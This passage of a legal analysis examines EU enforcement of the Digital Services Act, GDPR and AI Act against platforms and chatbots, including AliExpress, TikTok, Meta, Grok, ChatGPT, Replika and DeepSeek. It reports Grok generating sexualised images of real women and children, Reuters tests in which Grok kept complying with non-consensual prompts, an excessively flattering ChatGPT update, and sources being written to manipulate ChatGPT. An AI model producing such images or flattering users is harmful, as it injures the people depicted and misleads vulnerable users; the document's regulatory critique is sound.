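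The Commission used similar reasoning in April, when it preliminarily found that Meta does not effectively keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, although Meta's terms exclude them. In July the Commission criticised the addictive design of both services, naming the same kinds of features as it had for TikTok.

### The first final decision on mitigation

AliExpress is the first company that the Commission has found in a final decision to have breached the duty to mitigate systemic risks. On 20 July 2026, it fined the marketplace €550 million for failings in both its risk assessment and its safeguards. The Commission's earlier fines were for transparency and related failings at X and for the risk assessment at Temu.

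Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. It also failed to measure properly whether illegal products reappeared in a similar form after removal. AliExpress had a penalty policy for sellers of illegal products but enforced it poorly, so their stores stayed open. Dishonest sellers could avoid compliance checks by putting a product in the wrong category, such as listing a toy as a decoration.

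The Commission thus judged a safeguard partly by how easily people can deliberately evade it. This is reasonable, since a check that stops only honest mistakes does little against deliberate fraud. The Commission also rejected size as a defence. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, says that "scale is not an excuse" in the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

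In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not adequately reflect the company's improvements. The company reportedly plans to appeal. It had until 20 October to submit an action plan. If the Board for Digital Services and the Commission each take the full month allowed, the Commission will decide on the plan by about 20 December.

### What each side gains from settling

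Under Article 71 of the DSA, a company under investigation can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding and the Commission closes that part of the case without finding a breach. The company avoids a fine, influences the wording of the remedy, and avoids an official finding that users could rely on if they sued for compensation. The Commission gets a remedy sooner and doesn't have to defend a finding of breach in court. If the company later breaks these commitments, the Commission can fine it for doing so without having to show that the original conduct was illegal.

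In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, a version of its app with a rewards programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking content and inviting friends. TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later.

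The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that TikTok's commitments became binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal.

TikTok gave up a new feature in two countries, which was probably less of a burden than a long dispute over a missing document. A similar settlement on addictive design would harm its business much more, because infinite scroll is central to its main app. Because TikTok quickly withdrew the programme, the Commission never had to decide which safeguards would have made the rewards acceptable, and other companies learned only that they must assess such a feature before launching it.

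On 18 June 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress that settled only part of its case, and issued the preliminary findings that led to the €550 million fine. *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* (Chapman, 2025) groups the commitments into six areas, including the transparency of recommendations and advertising and researchers' access to data. An independent trustee monitors AliExpress's compliance and reports to the Commission once a year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

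Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the Commission later found that the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification. The criticism about verification is a little surprising, since the Commission had accepted the arrangement with the trustee. A trustee can confirm that a company has built a promised tool, but can't judge whether it works well enough if the commitment sets no target. A company that settles one part of a case should therefore not expect its commitments to protect it from a fine for the rest.

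| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments | 3.5 months |
| AliExpress, settled part | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments | 15 months |
| AliExpress, contested part | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine | 28 months |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings | Almost 24 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings | About 31 months |

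### What auditors and annual reports add

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain how it will follow them or why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

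An auditor can easily check that a screen-time prompt appears after an hour, but judging whether the prompt is effective is much harder because Article 35 does not specify how much the risk must fall. The platform also chooses its auditor. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

In the addictive design case against TikTok, the Commission relied on the company's risk assessments and internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts. Its evidence against Meta included public sources, replies to its questions and complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Commission does not name the audits among its main evidence against either company. If its findings are right, four years of risk assessments and the audits that followed did not make Meta deal with scams properly.

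Article 35(2) also requires the European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the main systemic risks and on best practices for mitigating them. The first two reports appeared in November 2025 and July 2026. They mostly list measures and do not rate how well each one works. A platform can use them to see what its competitors do, but a measure's inclusion in a report does not show that it is adequate.

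The reports are more useful for identifying risks. According to Jahangir, the second report found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' assessments had missed. It also described sellers who change a listing or return under a new name after a marketplace removes their product, a problem the Commission found at AliExpress.

### Unclear standards and slow cases

Platforms complain that the Commission has not made clear in advance what it expects. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba, which owns AliExpress, referred to the Commission's "evolving expectations". Tar (2026) writes in *AliExpress case signals EU Commission openness to settlements, larger fine risks* that companies still have limited guidance on implementing the DSA.

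The Commission has partly addressed the uncertainty about what the DSA requires. It published guidelines on election risks in 2024 and on protecting minors in 2025, and the latter recommend turning off features such as autoplay for minors by default. It also reduced AliExpress's fine because the DSA was new. However, the guidelines on minors do not establish what TikTok must do for adults, and reducing a fine does not clarify which measures a company must take.

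Civil society groups are more worried about delay. In *EU* (2026), Amnesty International called the February findings against TikTok overdue and urged the Commission to enforce the law. By July 2026, almost three years after the first platforms had to comply, the Commission had issued only three fines under the DSA.

Commission officials replied in November that they had spent two and a half years building some of the world's most advanced tools for investigating platforms. They keep their testing methods secret so that companies cannot game the tests. This is a good reason to hide the test accounts, but the Commission could still publish the results it expects, such as how quickly a feed should change after a user taps "not interested".

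Dittmer, of Amnesty International, agrees with the platforms that the standards are not clear enough, but draws a different conclusion. She wants binding design standards, and she wants companies to have to prove that they comply. At present, the regulator has to prove a breach using risk assessments that the companies write themselves.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals such as viewing time. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The ban would not apply to adults' feeds, where the Commission would still have to show case by case that a platform's safeguards do not work.

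## Grok and ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On TikTok, Facebook and AliExpress, other people make the videos, advertisements and listings that cause harm, and the company has to limit how far they spread. A generative AI tool produces the content itself, so its provider can also prevent harmful content from being generated. In March 2024, the Commission asked several large services, including Bing and Google Search, how they were reducing the risks of generative AI. In 2026, it opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It has not yet ruled on the safeguards of either.

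### What Grok produced

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to alter photographs posted on the network by giving Grok a short written instruction. Many users did this to photographs of real people, and Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000.

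The figure of 23,000 is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It implies that the sample contained about 100 sexualised images of children, so the true total could easily be a fifth higher or lower. Some of these images may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material. Saying "at least 23,000" is therefore too confident, though a lower figure would hardly help X.

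### What the Commission is investigating

*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 26 January 2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The investigation also covers whether X assessed those risks and sent the Commission a report *before* it launched the features. The Commission also extended its 2023 case on X's recommendations to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok.

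IT-Online lists possible infringements of Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). The reference to Article 42(2) is puzzling, because that paragraph concerns figures on content moderators, while the duty to send risk assessment reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4).

The rule on assessment before launch applies to features "likely to have a critical impact" on a platform's risks. X added Grok's functions in stages from 2024, so it could argue that a chatbot answering questions did not meet this test. That argument would be much harder to make for a tool that edits photos of real people on request, since apps that undress people in photos had been a known problem for years. A competent auditor would have raised this risk in December 2025 without knowing what would follow.

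Vergnolle reports that X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok as a risk. She argues that each of the three variants of Grok that X offers is either part of X's service or a "related system" that Article 34 also covers. Her argument is convincing for the variant that replies to posts on X, because its images appear in the same feed as other posts. It is more open to dispute for a separate Grok app. X may have given the Commission an assessment of Grok that it did not publish, since platforms can remove confidential material from their public reports.

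If no assessment exists, the Commission has an easy first case, because it could penalise X for the omission alone, as it penalised Temu for a poor assessment, without deciding how good an image filter has to be. Vergnolle also found that one of X's reports rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item", while describing the area as highly adversarial.

### The safeguards X added afterwards

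In early January, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal.

The first measure was a poor safeguard because, although it reduced the number of people who could make the images and made those users easier to identify, an image made by a subscriber does the same harm to the person shown. The second addressed the harm directly, so it should be judged by whether it worked. Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not consented. The chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43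 in late January. By then, Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such images.

If a block covers only the account and not the chatbot, a user can make the image in the chatbot and then post it on X, where it does the same damage. The Commission judged AliExpress's checks partly by how easily dishonest sellers could get round them, and it could apply the same reasoning to such a block.

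X would struggle to defend a weak filter as proportionate. It could disable the editing of real people's photographs until the filter worked and would lose little by doing so, since nobody has a strong legitimate interest in making fake images of strangers undressed. Article 35 also lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the possible measures, but a label that helps against a fake speech by a politician does little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake image of her undressed.

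Staffing may also count against X. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A small team can build a good filter, so staffing is weaker evidence than test results would be, but such a small team makes it harder for X to claim that it took the risk seriously.

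The case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The TikTok Lite case, which also concerned a risk assessment before launch, took 105 days. Data protection authorities are examining Grok separately under the GDPR.

X had already received the first fine under the DSA, of €120 million, on 5 December 2025. The fine was for breaching transparency rules (Crowdfund Insider, *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions*, 2026). The Commission objected to the design of X's blue checkmark, which users could buy without a real identity check, and to shortcomings in its archive of advertisements and in researchers' access to data. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, and the Commission approved an action plan from the company in July. A platform can meet these transparency rules and still have a dangerous chatbot, so the decision is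 very little help in judging whether X's safeguards against harmful content are adequate.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Its announcement, reprinted as EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, briefly explains that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, which includes a paragraph of text with links.

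OpenAI was poorly placed to dispute this. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the company's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as an online search engine since 2024. OpenAI also reported 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier confirmed that the published figures count only search. This way of counting supports a narrow view of what the DSA covers.

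In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue for a broader classification. They say ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it answers from what the model learned in training, because people use it for the same purpose. They also see custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up and share, as a feature of an online platform. The argument about purpose goes too far, because doctors and encyclopaedias also answer people's questions without searching "all websites". The point about custom GPTs is stronger, because sharing user-made tools with the public is close to what platforms do.

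Another objection to the platform label, made by Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, is that it would have given OpenAI the legal protection of companies that host other people's content. This seems overstated, because the DSA's hosting exemption covers only information provided by a user, and the label would not make the model's own sentences user-provided. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines are themselves hosting services. If so, avoiding the platform label would make little difference.

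### Which conversations the designation covers

Stan, relaying a Politico report, writes that a request for the names of the candidates in a local election, for example, should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

This boundary will be hard to apply. ChatGPT often turns search on or off automatically, so one conversation can move in and out of the covered function without the user noticing. The same model also writes answers with and without search, so if it tends to flatter users or invent facts, OpenAI cannot easily correct this for search alone.

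Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The Commission has left this open. Its announcement mentions powers to investigate related systems "where applicable", without naming any. The argument is good where chat affects search results, for example when earlier messages influence which sources the model picks, but weaker for a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches.

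### What a chatbot's risk assessment must contain

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply by January 2027, so its first risk assessment is due then. The four groups of risk in Article 34 might apply to ChatGPT as follows.

| Risk group | How ChatGPT could contribute | Evidence OpenAI could collect |
|---|---|---|
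| Illegal content | Answers that lead users to illegal goods or material | Results of test searches in every EU language |
| Fundamental rights, including media pluralism | False claims about real people; fewer visits to the news sites it summarises | Error rates for named people; how often users open the sources |
| Elections, public debate and public security | Wrong voting information; a one-sided choice of sources | Answers compared with official information before each election |
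| Public health, minors and well-being | Bad medical advice; answers that worsen a mental health crisis | Long test conversations reviewed by clinicians |

The assessment must also cover the causes of these risks, such as the way ChatGPT selects and ranks sources. OpenAI began expanding advertising in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation, so it must examine whether advertisements add to the risks. It must also examine manipulation of ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse note that website owners already write pages so that ChatGPT will use them, and a propagandist can do the same.

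A low error rate can still be a serious risk for a service as large as ChatGPT. If one in ten of its 159.1 million search users asked how or when to vote, and 0.5% of the answers were wrong, about 80,000 people would receive false information. OpenAI would need to know whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated in one small country, where they could affect the election result.

The safety tests that AI developers already publish would not be enough under the Digital Services Act. The Commission faulted Temu for relying on general information about online shopping, and testing a model in English without web search is similarly general. Vermeulen, quoted by PYMNTS, warned that OpenAI cannot get away with a "copy/paste job" of its existing practice.

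The duty to assess features before launch may cause the most friction. MLex raised the possibility that designation would slow OpenAI's updates to the models in ChatGPT. A company could argue that replacing one model with another does not add a new "functionality", the term used in the DSA, but a model update can change the risks more than a new button does. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which can be dangerous for a user with delusions. A workable approach would be to run a fixed set of tests before every update and carry out a full assessment if the results get worse.

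### Where the DSA and the AI Act overlap

OpenAI also has duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which cover the model wherever it is used, including in other companies' products, whereas the DSA concerns one service and its effects in the EU. Some work can serve both laws, such as testing whether the model helps people run disinformation campaigns. Figures on how often ChatGPT sends readers to newspapers matter only for the DSA, while a test of whether the model could escape human control belongs under the AI Act. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, expects that in-house lawyers will have to do substantial work to compare the two sets of duties, because they do not match neatly.

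Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models embedded in a very large platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's rules on managing risk. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should therefore be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

The presumption covers a model only as far as it is embedded in the designated service. Within that limit, OpenAI could answer a question about its model by pointing to its DSA assessment, but not when it sells access to the same model to a bank. OpenAI must also still examine the model, because nobody can identify the risks that the DSA leaves out without looking for them.

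The recital is also badly worded. Read literally, its presumption covers a company that is subject to the DSA's rules even if it breaks them. X could then claim to have met duties under the AI Act without having made the risk assessment that the DSA requires. A court would very probably require the company to have made the assessment first.

The strongest limit on the presumption is that it appears in a recital, which is not binding. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble cannot justify departing from its provisions, and Article 55 contains no exception for models inside large platforms. The presumption can still influence how the Commission uses its discretion, for instance in deciding whether to accept one well-made test under both laws.

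The 2026 amendments make the DSA the first point of entry for AI systems built into the largest services, so the Commission should start there, but the duties on the underlying model still apply. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect only on 2 December 2026, so it cannot cover what Grok produced the previous winter. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The ban does fill a gap, because it also covers small undressing apps that will never have 45 million users. But X had already had duties under the DSA for more than two years when it launched the editing tool.

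## Data protection authorities and generative AI

The GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data, however few users it has, so data protection authorities could act against AI providers early. Italy's authority, the Garante, took ChatGPT offline in the country more than three years before the DSA's strictest duties began to apply to the service in August 2026. Data protection authorities have mostly examined whether a provider had a legal ground for using people's data, told people about that use and kept children off its service.

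### How Italy stopped ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the bug, it objected that OpenAI trained its models on people's data without telling them and without a legal ground, that ChatGPT produced false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

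The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven before the authority would suspend the stop order. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training that also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users before they registered. It had to give people ways to object to training and to correct false information about themselves. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and had to rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", a ground that applies unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. It also had to ask users their age. The last two conditions, a plan to verify users' ages and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

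ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Lewis Silkin (2023) reports that the Garante acknowledged several improvements, including an information page for users and non-users.

Most of the conditions required OpenAI to provide a tool, without specifying how well it had to work. The age gate relied on the date of birth that users typed in, so a 12-year-old could pass it by entering a false one. The Garante allowed for the limits of the technology by accepting deletion of false information where correction was impossible. OpenAI later said that it corrects errors through further training where it can, and otherwise stops the model from giving out the information.

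For the stricter age checks, OpenAI hired the company Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large at every age, about one in three 12-year-olds would pass as 13. Raising the pass mark to 16 would let through only about 4% of 12-year-olds, but would also turn away four in five 14-year-olds. Users could instead prove their age with an identity document, which is more accurate but requires them to hand over more data.

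### What the €15 million fine was for

In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), €9 million was for failings over the legal ground for training, transparency and age checks. A further €5.68 million was for the information campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Garante.

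The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis for processing personal data before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI and its lawyers began documenting their assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that a free online service available worldwide is offered to Europeans from its first day, whether or not the company expects it to succeed. It also rejected the defence that OpenAI was a small research organisation with limited resources.

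The Garante penalised the lack of a proper assessment, as the Commission later did with Temu. It considered the Irish regulator responsible for deciding whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data at all.

The transparency failings were easier to prove. In March 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and did not explain that the company trained its models on personal data. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications, but the Garante doubted that ordinary people would look there. The lack of explanation matters most for people who never used the service, because more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources and could have included information about anyone in Italy who was mentioned online.

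OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but the company had no way of checking this. It argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The Garante accepted that Europe had no agreed standard for reliable age checks, but held that this did not excuse OpenAI's failure to check ages at all. By the same reasoning, any company in a new field would find it hard to defend doing nothing until experts agree on a method.

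The fine for the campaign seems high, at 38% of the total. OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, but it had not agreed the content with the Garante. The Garante also thought the effort was too small to reach the public. OpenAI had disobeyed an order, which the GDPR punishes as severely as a breach of its basic principles.

The Garante made no finding on accuracy, although Chiara (2025) lists it among the infringements. The Garante considered ChatGPT's false statements about people a continuing problem and passed the question to Ireland. The final order also cites Article 32, on security, but in its reasoning the Garante found an infringement only of Article 33, on reporting data breaches. The reference to Article 32 is probably a clerical error. The Garante attributed the bug to a fault in a few lines of code, noted that OpenAI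 had fixed it quickly and did not conclude that the company's security had been inadequate.

### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it in full. The court held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was too high.

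Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after Italy's Garante formally opened its penalty proceedings.

The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending cases pass to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. According to the opinion, the question arises "mainly" for continuing infringements, but the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She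 also thought it illogical to examine the nature of an infringement before knowing which authority may do so.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, objects that the court never explained how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland lacks that power, nobody can punish the launch of ChatGPT. A company under investigation by a dozen authorities could also open an office in one EU country a month before the first fine and leave all of them without jurisdiction.

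The critique is right about the incentive but may overstate the gap. The 2019 opinion describes the lead authority as continuing the transferred case in cooperation with the others, which makes little sense if it can't rule on past conduct. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and the Italian judge did not ask it to. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when it received the ruling.

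### Why Replika's age checks failed

Replika is a chatbot that plays a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it on 2 February 2023, partly because it gave children unsuitable replies. Its American developer, Luka, excluded minors in its terms but, according to the EDPB's *AI*, had no age checks at registration or during use.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes what Luka added after the block:

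- New users had to enter a date of birth that made them at least 18.
- Anyone refused had to wait 24 hours before entering a different date. Luka enforced this by recognising the account and placing a cookie in the browser.
- If a user's messages identified them as a minor, the chatbot sent them back to the age question.

In July 2023, Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions for lifting the block. The EDPB reports that the Garante's technical checks later found several remaining deficiencies in the age verification. Judging by the design, one likely deficiency is that all three measures depend on what the user types, so a child who lies the first time meets no obstacle. Another is that a child who tells the truth can try again at once with another browser and email address. The analysis of messages is the only measure that could detect a lie, but it only leads to a prompt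 for the user to state their age again.

Luka's checks therefore largely matched what the Garante had asked for, but they were ineffective. An authority that relied only on Luka's letter might have closed the case.

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply. The fine also covered an inadequate privacy policy and Luka's failure to identify a legal ground before February 2023. The Garante's press release on the case, *AI*, announced a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. Luka has challenged the fine in court. It had told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If a court accepted that, Luka could argue, as OpenAI did in Rome, that the wrong authority had fined it.

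### DeepSeek and the refusal to answer

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal ground, and whether they stored the data in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and blocked the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January.

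This decision was easier than the one on Replika because the Garante did not have to assess any safeguards. A company that has to demonstrate compliance but provides no evidence fails, however good its safeguards are. The block was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### When a model contains personal data

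Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has relied more on negotiation. In June 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It then asked the EDPB for a common European position, which the board adopted that December as Opinion 28/2024.

The opinion deals first with whether the GDPR applies to a finished model. A language model consists of numbers, but it can sometimes repeat pieces of its training data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data used to train it from the model itself, and that the model reveals such data in reply to a query, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that gives out a private person's phone number in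 reply to an ordinary question would not be anonymous.

Developers who claim that a model is anonymous have to support the claim with evidence. An authority will look at how they selected and cleaned the training data, whether they used techniques that limit memorisation, and how well the model withstood known attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct the training data. Poor documentation can itself breach the duty to demonstrate compliance.

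If the model is not anonymous, or if the training itself involved personal data, the developer needs a legal ground. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can be one, provided that the developer really needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Mitigating measures can tip that balance, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The opinion gives examples:

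- replacing names and other identifiers in the training data
- leaving out risky sources, and websites that object to automated collection
- waiting between collecting data and using them, so that people have time to object
- letting people opt out without giving a reason
- filtering the model's answers so that they do not reveal personal data

The EDPB describes these as examples and does not rank them or set a minimum, so a developer could adopt several and still fall short.

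Unlawful training does not automatically make later use of the model unlawful. If the same company trains a non-anonymous model and then uses it, the authority has to examine how far the original breach affects that use. If a bank uses another company's model, it should check beforehand where the training data came from and whether an authority has found an infringement. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original breach does not affect its later use.

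Under the last rule, the authority can still punish a developer for unlawful training, even if the developer cleans up afterwards. It can also order the developer to delete the unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train would be a far greater loss than any fine in this section.

### Why Ireland and a German court let Meta train

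Meta resumed its plan in May 2025. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it had by then improved its notices and objection forms and added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. It had also given users longer notice. The DPC announced on 21 May that Meta had responded to its recommendations, but did not formally approve the training. It required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

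A German consumer organisation sought an injunction to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to begin. The judges provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. They recognised that the posts could include sensitive data and data about children or people who had no account. But Meta was using only posts that anyone could already see, had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private.

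This reasoning is weakest for people who appear in somebody else's post, because they can't make that post private and may not know it exists. The judges also decided in summary proceedings, which left little room to test whether Meta's filters worked. Their ruling is good evidence that such a set of safeguards can support legitimate interest, but it gives little guidance on how effective each safeguard has to be.

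### Three Irish actions over Grok

X cooperated less with the DPC than Meta had. In August 2024, the DPC urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed data, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people that Grok had produced. The Commission is also examining these images under the DSA. The DPC's second inquiry covers data protection by design and whether X assessed the risks beforehand. It could lead to a ruling on whether an AI provider adequately prevented harmful output, at least where the output shows a real person. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision in either inquiry by early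 December 2026.

### Which safeguards the authorities have judged

| Subject | What authorities and courts have decided |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | OpenAI and Luka identified none in time (the OpenAI finding fell with the fine); Meta's legitimate interest was sufficient on a provisional view |
| Transparency | OpenAI's and Luka's privacy policies were inadequate; Meta improved its notices before it resumed training |
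| Age checks | OpenAI and Luka had none at first; Luka's later checks were still deficient |
| Accuracy | No finding; the Garante referred ChatGPT's errors to Ireland |
| Security | No finding of weak security; the Garante penalised OpenAI for failing to report a breach |

Age checks are the only safeguard in the table that an authority clearly tested in operation and found inadequate. The other findings mostly concern documents, such as a missing assessment or an incomplete privacy policy.

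OpenAI described its safeguards against harmful output to the Garante at length. It said it had removed some dangerous material from the training data, hired experts to attack the model, trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built classifiers to detect such requests. The Garante recorded these measures as part of OpenAI's defence on protecting children. It did not assess how often they failed, and did not need to, because the infringement was the absence of age checks at registration.

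None of these authorities has tested whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. The GDPR protects people whose data a company processes, and a model can give dangerous instructions without processing any personal data. The tests against data extraction in Opinion 28/2024 are the closest equivalent, because they also assess what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

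### Did the orders or the fines change more?

Providers changed their products soon after an authority threatened to stop them, and long before it fined anyone.

| Service | What the authority did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Stop order, February 2023 | Reported a new age gate and privacy policy within 57 days |
| ChatGPT | Stop order, March 2023 | Met the main conditions within 29 days |
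| Meta AI | Negotiated a pause, June 2024 | Added safeguards and resumed after almost a year |
| Grok | Urgent court application, August 2024 | Agreed to stop using the posts by September |
| DeepSeek | Stop order, January 2025 | Remained blocked in March 2026 |

The fine against OpenAI came 19 months after the stop order, and the Rome court had suspended it by March 2025 in exchange for a bank guarantee. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. It was only 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover. Courts can also overturn fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that in the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR,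 but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

The comparison is slightly biased against fines, because OpenAI had already made the main changes by the time the Garante fined it, and the possibility of a fine may be one reason companies obey orders. The stop order also didn't cause every change that followed. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the order and had drafted its assessment of legitimate interest in February, although the Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the company would not have established a European presence or published a privacy policy for Europe voluntarily. The order's effect is clearer in the age gate and the speed of the other changes.

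Stop orders work only if the company wants the market enough to change its practices, which DeepSeek apparently did not. They also affect users. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT, its 1.8 million monthly users in Italy lost the service for a month. An authority therefore needs good grounds for urgency. If it has them, the one-stop shop hinders a stop order less than it hinders a fine, because the GDPR lets any national authority impose provisional measures for up to three months. The Tribunale di Roma expressly recognised this exception.

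As with the TikTok Lite settlement, other companies learn little from the negotiations with Meta. A developer planning to train on public posts can copy Meta's list of safeguards, but it can't tell which ones the DPC considered essential, or how well an output filter has to work to avoid an objection.

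## The AI Act's duty on frontier models and its first enforcement

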